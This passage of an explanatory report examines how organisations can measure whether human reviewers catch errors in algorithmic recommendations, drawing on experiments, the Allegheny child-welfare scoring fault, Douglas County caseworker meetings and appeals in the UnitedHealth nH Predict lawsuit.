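When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. The researchers take the 71.9% of disputes in which participants rejected wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it, but participants also rejected right advice about 70% of the time. A simpler interpretation is that they usually stuck to their first answer.

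With explanations, they switched in 38.9% of the disputes where the AI was right and 30.5% of those where it was wrong. This is some evidence that they could tell good advice from bad, although each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points. Neither group was significantly more accurate with the AI than without it.

Other experiments show why it helps to report both measures. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. People seemed to follow the AI more often overall, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

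A single combined score can hide whether people have become better at noticing wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by two to four points overall, but their effect on how often people followed right advice did not measurably differ from their effect on how often people followed wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice only about 40% of the time, with or without explanations. If most advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often can raise the combined score, even if they become no better at noticing errors.

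### Does it help to judge first?

A manager might want caseworkers to always decide before seeing the software's answer, so that it can't influence their initial judgment. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a medical experiment that supports this practice. Researchers led by Orson Xu asked nearly 800 people to diagnose skin conditions with help from an AI. Participants who saw its answer before forming their own were more likely to defer to it. Even doctors did this, and they deferred particularly strongly when they also saw an explanation written by a language model first.

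The experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, also found a large difference between doctors and laypeople. These explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, laypeople would benefit on average only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time. Doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred more to wrong advice than experienced doctors did.

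Judging first doesn't always protect people, though. In the heart-sound study described earlier, once the AI began to fail, participants who answered first did worse than those who saw its recommendation straight away. An organisation should therefore test the practice on its own reviewers before adopting it.

### Choosing between the designs

A judge-first test gives more information about each case, but it can change the behaviour it measures. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may stick to their first guess, and many real decisions don't include an independent human judgment before the AI gives its answer. The hotel-review participants may have switched so rarely partly because they had already committed to an answer. A caseworker who normally sees the recommendation at once might defer to it much more often than her judge-first results suggest.

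An office could test whether software recommendations influence caseworkers' decisions by randomly assigning claims to three groups. Caseworkers would see the recommendation immediately, only after making a first decision, or not at all. If their final decisions match the software's on 98% of claims when they see the recommendation immediately, but on only 91% when they decide first, then deciding first has changed their final decisions. The office could find out whether the change is an improvement by checking the claims on which caseworkers and the software disagreed against better evidence.

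If an unaided decision takes 20 minutes and a review takes five, asking caseworkers to decide every claim before they see the software's output would cancel out all the time the software saves. Doing this for a random sample of one claim in 20 would take much less time, although caseworkers might take more care with a claim when they have to give their own answer first.

Hiding the output in some cases leaves the ordinary review process unchanged in the others, but it can harm people if the output is useful. A hospital with good evidence that its software finds missed cancers could hardly justify withholding the results from half its patients. In Dane County, nobody knew whether the score helped, so a trial was easier to defend. But the county didn't wait for the answer. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a December memo, announced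 that from January staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody. The final report, which found no benefit and no harm, appeared four years later.

An organisation can avoid most of the risk by hiding the output only until the reviewer has made a first decision, or by giving copies of closed cases to colleagues who haven't seen the output. Decisions on the copies affect nobody, but people may work differently when they know this. The colleagues should also have the same information and about as much time as the original reviewers had.

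Some outputs can't be hidden from the reviewer. When a coding agent asks permission to run a command, a user who can't see the command has nothing to approve. A researcher could ask the user to write a command instead, but different commands can solve the same problem, so a mismatch wouldn't mean that the user objected to the agent's choice. Planted errors suit this kind of review better because they change the output instead of removing it.

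The caseworkers didn't copy the hidden outputs, but even 96% agreement does not show that the outputs are right. People and software can make the same mistake independently, as when both rely on a payroll record that omits a second job.

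## Estimating the catch rate from ordinary records

Planting errors and hiding outputs both change what reviewers see, and some organisations can't justify that. A child protection agency, for example, could hardly give its staff false risk scores to test whether they notice. But software also produces wrong outputs by accident, and records of what reviewers did next can show how often they caught the errors.

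### A software fault at a child welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave a risk score to the child welfare hotline screeners mentioned earlier, who decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For each child involved, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to estimate the risk that the child will be removed from home and the risk that somebody will report the family again. The screener sees the highest of these estimates as a single score from 1 to 20. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case for "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

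Until February 2019, the tool calculated many of these scores wrongly, mainly because database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the county's records, such as a family's history with the child welfare system. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct facts themselves. Researchers later obtained the score each screener should have seen, which came from rerunning the model on corrected data.

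De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the screeners' decisions on right and wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and about 30% otherwise. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have sent the same share of cases for investigation at each score, whether or not it was right.

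The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. When screeners investigated cases in this range, the county later provided services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The mandatory flags give weaker evidence. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They therefore overrode about 34% of all flags and about 43% of the mistaken ones, a difference of only nine percentage points.

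The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later reanalysed the fault in a second paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Among the 10,946 cases they studied, the displayed score was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%, though many of the errors were small. The tool failed to flag 1,958 of the 2,849 cases it should have flagged, but it wrongly flagged only 41. If the 57% comes from about 41 cases, its margin of error is around 15 points, so the nine-point difference could be due to chance.

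### What the fault could not show

These results don't show that screeners noticed any wrong scores. A screener who ignored the tool and relied on the call and the county's records would also have investigated more of the cases scored too low, because those families' histories were more worrying than the scores suggested.

After the tool arrived, however, screeners investigated 77% of the cases whose correct score called for a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. The most plausible reading is that they gave the score some weight and also used what they knew from elsewhere.

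The fault also didn't affect cases at random, whereas a planned experiment would have assigned the errors randomly. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. Among cases with the same correct score, screeners were more likely to investigate those where the displayed score was too low. Once investigated, these families were also more likely to need services, so they were probably at higher risk than the correct score indicated. Screeners may have been responding to that extra risk, which makes it hard to say how much they resisted the wrong score's influence.

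The researchers also could not reproduce the fault. If they had, they could have worked out which cases from before the tool existed would have received wrong scores, and checked how screeners treated them.

The reanalysis found little sign that screeners overlooked children at risk because a score was too low. Wrong flags may have had more influence. Staff seemed more likely to investigate wrongly flagged cases than similar cases without a flag, and the families they investigated were less likely to need services. The researchers describe this as a hint of automation bias rather than a firm result because there were only 41 cases.

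The county learned whether a family needed services only if it investigated, so the records might contain no sign that a screener had wrongly closed a case. The "correct" score is the one the model would have produced without the fault, and it can still be a poor prediction for a particular child. The fault therefore tested how people handled calculation errors, and the model's other errors may be harder to spot.

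### Experience and wrong scores

Many of the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would cope as well. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked there before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior screeners, who had only worked with it, and 49 temporary staff.

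Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones. Among similar cases, a score one point higher was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in the chance that a junior screener would investigate, compared with 0.8 for a senior screener. But experience made no clear difference to how screeners handled wrong scores. In cases without a mandatory flag, investigation rates were higher when the score was too low, by about 14 percentage points among senior screeners and temporary staff and 15 among junior screeners.

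Screeners adjusted much less for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. Across all staff and cases, they were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when a displayed score was too low than when the same score was right, but only about four points less likely when it was too high. A single catch rate for the hotline would hide this difference. Screeners may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily.

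The screeners did not notice the fault in the two and a half years it lasted, although their decisions partly made up for it. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment also did not notice their system getting worse.

### Recordings of caseworkers discussing a score

Records of what people said can show why they agreed or disagreed with a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. The county had randomly given some teams access to a new score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams were supposed to look at the score only after their initial discussion.

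The score changed just two decisions. In both cases, the team had planned not to investigate but reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other). Caseworkers mostly dismissed scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their decision, they usually said the tool had missed or overemphasised something. For example, they closed one case with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the concerns behind it.

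They might have been right about that case. The tool used a family's history but not the new report, while the caseworkers had to decide whether the new report justified an investigation. They could therefore disagree with the score without finding an error in it, so an override rate for these teams would be hard to interpret.

The caseworkers did not question scores that matched their own assessments. If a team underestimated a danger and the score was also too low, the score would only have made the team more confident.

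Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions. But their sample was too small to rule out that the odds of an investigation were about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The caseworkers knew they were being filmed, and the tool was new, so they may have since changed how they use it.

### Override rates where the system is weaker

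Most organisations will never have a fault as well documented as Allegheny's, but many know that their software is better at some cases than others. If reviewers can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, they should override more often where the software makes more errors. The earlier equation for the override rate shows this when its terms are rearranged:

override rate = f + e·(d − f)

As the error rate e rises, the override rate rises in proportion to d − f, the gap between the catch rate and the false override rate. If this gap is the same in two groups of cases, an auditor can calculate it:

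d − f = difference in override rates ÷ difference in error rates

Suppose a benefits office knows from an outside audit that its software makes errors in 2% of employees' claims and 12% of self-employed people's claims. Two teams review both kinds of claim.

| | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate | 2% | 12% |
| First team's override rate | 2% | 7% |
| Second team's override rate | 2% | 2% |

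The first team's override rate rises by five points when the error rate rises by ten, so d − f is 50 points. Putting this into the equation gives a false override rate of 1% and a catch rate of 51%. The second team's override rate doesn't rise, which suggests that it rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate.

Both conclusions depend on the assumption that a team's catch rate and false override rate are the same for employees and the self-employed. A third team might distrust self-employed people and reject 7% of their claims at random. It would have the same override rates as the first team even if it could not recognise errors. Checking whether the overrides were right would distinguish the two teams. In 1,000 self-employed claims, the first team would make about 70 overrides, of which 61 would be right. The third team would also make 70, but only about eight would be right.

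A flat override rate can mislead too. The second team might be as good as the first with employees' claims but find errors in self-employed claims much harder to see. With a false override rate of 1%, its figures would imply a catch rate of 51% for employees and only 9% for the self-employed. The team would need help with self-employed claims, and it would be unfair to say it rejects outputs at random. Comparisons like this are also unreliable if different people handle the two groups, or if overriding takes more paperwork for one of them.

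### Before and after a software change

Comparing the same reviewers before and after an update avoids some of these problems. If an update cuts the software's error rate from 10% to 2%, competent reviewers should override it less often. If their override rate stays the same, they may have been rejecting outputs for reasons unrelated to errors.

Allegheny's repair in February 2019 allows a similar comparison. Cheng and Chouldechova ran separate regressions for the periods during the fault and after the repair to study racial differences, and the results also show how closely decisions followed the displayed score. Among similar cases, a one-point higher score was associated with a 0.6-percentage-point higher chance of investigation during the fault and a 1.9-percentage-point higher chance after the repair. People who followed the score blindly would have followed it equally closely in both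 periods.

The increase doesn't show that screeners began to trust the tool more. The repaired score agreed better with the facts screeners could already see, so it would have matched their decisions more closely even if they had never looked at it. Staff or the kinds of calls may also have changed between the end of the first period, in July 2018, and the start of the second.

Updates bring two other complications. Managers usually announce that a new version is better, so reviewers may stop checking it carefully just as their override rate would have fallen anyway. Developers also tend to fix the obvious errors first, leaving those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Comparing the office with one that hasn't installed the update would help rule out seasonal changes and new rules that affect both, but not these two effects.

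### On either side of a threshold

Many systems turn a score into a recommendation at a fixed threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold can be almost identical but receive opposite recommendations, so an auditor can use them to measure the recommendation's influence without hiding it from reviewers.

Suppose software recommends an award if a claim scores at least 50, and about half of the claims near that threshold are valid. A caseworker who judges these claims well might award 49% of those that score 49 and 51% of those that score 50, overriding about half of the software's recommendations for them. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation would award none of the claims that score 49 and all of those that score 50. Both could still have very high overall agreement rates if few claims score close to 50.

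Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*. It measures influence only on borderline cases, and it doesn't show whether that influence is good. It also requires cases on either side of the threshold to be alike. Fogliato and colleagues rejected the method for Allegheny because many of the model's inputs are yes-or-no items or counts. A single input can move a family across the threshold, so the families on either side may differ in important ways. The mandatory flag would have caused another problem because it added both a warning and a requirement for a supervisor's approval.

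Staff can also spoil the comparison by changing the inputs, as some Polish counsellors did. If caseworkers adjust the answers of claimants they want to help until the score reaches 50, those claimants will be in the group just above the threshold rather than the group just below it.

### Rechecking a sample of approvals

The most direct way to estimate a catch rate from old records is to look for the errors that reviewers missed. An organisation takes a random sample of approved outputs and asks someone to recheck them carefully.

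Suppose reviewers handled 10,000 cases and overrode 100 outputs, and a later check finds that 60 of these overrides were right. The office then rechecks 1,000 of the 9,900 approvals and finds four errors. At that rate, all 9,900 approvals contain about 40. The reviewers therefore caught 60 of about 100 errors:

catch rate = right overrides ÷ (right overrides + estimated missed errors) = 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60%

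The recheck also fills in the rest of the table that an approval log leaves blank.

| | Reviewer rejected | Reviewer approved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 60 | about 40 | about 100 |
| Correct output | 40 | about 9,860 | about 9,900 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system's error rate is about 1%, and the false override rate is about 0.4%. Estimating these rates did not require planting errors or hiding outputs.

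The estimate is rough because it depends on only four errors. Another random sample of 1,000 might easily have contained two or seven. The 95% range for the number of missed errors runs from about 11 to 101, so the catch rate could be roughly 37% to 85%. The office can say that its reviewers catch some errors and probably miss a good many, but it can't say whether they catch most of them. With ten times as many cases and ten times as many rechecks, the range for the catch rate would narrow to about 53–68%.

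Even if 1,000 rechecked approvals are all correct, the remaining approvals could contain around 30 errors, by a common rule of thumb that sets the highest plausible error rate at three divided by the sample size. The catch rate could then be as low as 67%.

An office can use its time better by rechecking more of the approvals that are likely to be wrong, such as self-employed claims. It then has to estimate the missed errors separately for each group and add the estimates together. It must also recheck a reasonable number of the other approvals, because even a very low error rate can produce many errors in a large group.

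### Why checking only the overrides misleads

Managers often examine overrides but not approvals, because overrides are fewer and reviewers may have had to explain them. In the example, the manager would learn that 60% of the overrides were right. This figure happens to equal the estimated catch rate, but it doesn't account for the errors that reviewers missed.

| Errors left among the approvals | Share of overrides that were right | Catch rate |
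|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 540 | 60% | 10% |

The manager's figure is the same in every row. Medical researchers call the resulting mistake *verification bias*. It arises when they confirm the diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive and so never find the cases the test missed. Doctronic's analysis of disagreements in Utah had the same gap.

### Who decides what counts as an error

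The person who rechecks the approvals can also make mistakes, which can change the result a great deal. If she finds four errors in her sample but misses half of those present, the sample really contained eight. About 80 errors would then remain among all the approvals, and the catch rate would be 43% instead of 60%.

When errors are rare, her false alarms matter just as much as the errors she misses. If she wrongly objects to two of the 1,000 approvals, half of the four "errors" are false alarms. About 20 real errors would remain, and the catch rate would be 75%. The office could ask a second person to examine every approval she marks as wrong, which would take little time. To find the errors she missed, somebody would also have to check a sample of the other approvals.

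She should reach her own decision before seeing the software's output or the original decision. Otherwise she may stay close to them, as the crowdworkers did with GPT-4's labels. She also needs better evidence than the first reviewer had, such as the claimant's payslips or tax return. Without it, she may miss the same errors.

Sometimes no amount of evidence can settle whether a decision was right, because the answer depends on the standard used. In Allegheny, a decision to investigate could count as right because the corrected score was high, because the family later received services, or because the child would otherwise have come to harm. Whether a family receives services also depends on another judgment by county staff. Cheng and Chouldechova concluded that they had no good measure of actual maltreatment, so they studied patterns in the decisions without saying which decisions were better.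 An organisation that publishes a catch rate should say which standard it used and who applied it.

### Appeals as evidence of missed errors

Appeals already provide a recheck, since an outsider reexamines the decision and may have new evidence. But appealed cases are not a random sample, because the people affected choose which decisions to appeal. A lawsuit over the insurer UnitedHealth shows how much this selection can matter.

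The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money, mostly for older Americans. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs say the tool has a "90% error rate". They base this on their allegation that more than 90% of coverage denials are reversed when patients appeal internally or to a federal administrative judge.

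They make this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but don't claim to know first-hand. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and says the figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just the company's own plans.

Even if the reversal rate is accurate, it isn't the error rate. The same complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That figure comes from a report on a different type of insurance, Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, but it illustrates the problem. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. If every appeal is decided correctly, two very different situations could produce these numbers.

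| | Patients with strong cases appeal more often | All patients are equally likely to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 5,000 (5%) | 90,000 (90%) |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 180 | 180 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 20 | 20 |
| Reversal rate | 90% | 90% |

The reversal rate is 90% in both columns, although one insurer is wrong 18 times as often as the other. Without knowing why patients appeal, an observer could conclude only that between 0.18% and 99.98% of the denials were wrong.

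Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, and their doctors may encourage them, so the reversal rate may well overstate the error rate. But the plaintiffs argue that many patients are too ill, or know too little about the process, to appeal. If the sickest patients have the strongest cases but are the least able to pursue them, many of the worst denials will never be appealed.

A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time. The patient may have sent new records, or their health may have worsened. Appeals also miss wrongful approvals, because a patient who receives more care than the plan should cover has no reason to appeal.

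### Whose errors the appeals reveal

A reversed denial shows a problem with the final decision, but the tool's output may have differed from that decision. UnitedHealth says that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. A company statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* says that only medical directors do. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says that the tool serves as "a guide" to the help a patient may need. If the directors often depart from the tool, its error rate could be much higher or lower than theirs.

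The plaintiffs allege that the company set a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the tool's prediction and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. UnitedHealth also denies this. If that target applied to each patient, staff could depart from a 20-day prediction by only about five hours, and their close agreement with the tool would not be evidence that its predictions were right.

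The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided how UnitedHealth used the tool, but its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on the tool's development and use, and on how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care. These documents could show whether staff were free to disagree, which the reversal rate can't. The remaining claims depend partly on this, because the plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In September 2026, UnitedHealth noted in its answer that the court had not yet allowed the case to proceed as a class action.

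The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The increase suggests that something important changed, but it doesn't isolate the tool's effect from other changes that came with naviHealth, or show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

### Using appeals without overreading them

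Successful appeals can still set an upper limit on a catch rate. The reviewers in the office described earlier made 60 right overrides in 10,000 cases. If claimants successfully appealed against 15 of the outputs those reviewers approved, and all 15 were errors, the reviewers caught at most 60 of 75 errors, or 80%. Further missed errors would lower the figure, and the recheck suggested that there were about 25 more. Managers can also use appeals to choose which kinds of error to plant in a later test.

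To estimate how many denials are wrong, an insurer has to look at the ones that nobody appealed. Independent doctors could review a random sample of 400 of them, using the patients' full records, and estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points. They would find about 19 wrong denials in the scenario in the first column of the table above, and about 360 in the second.
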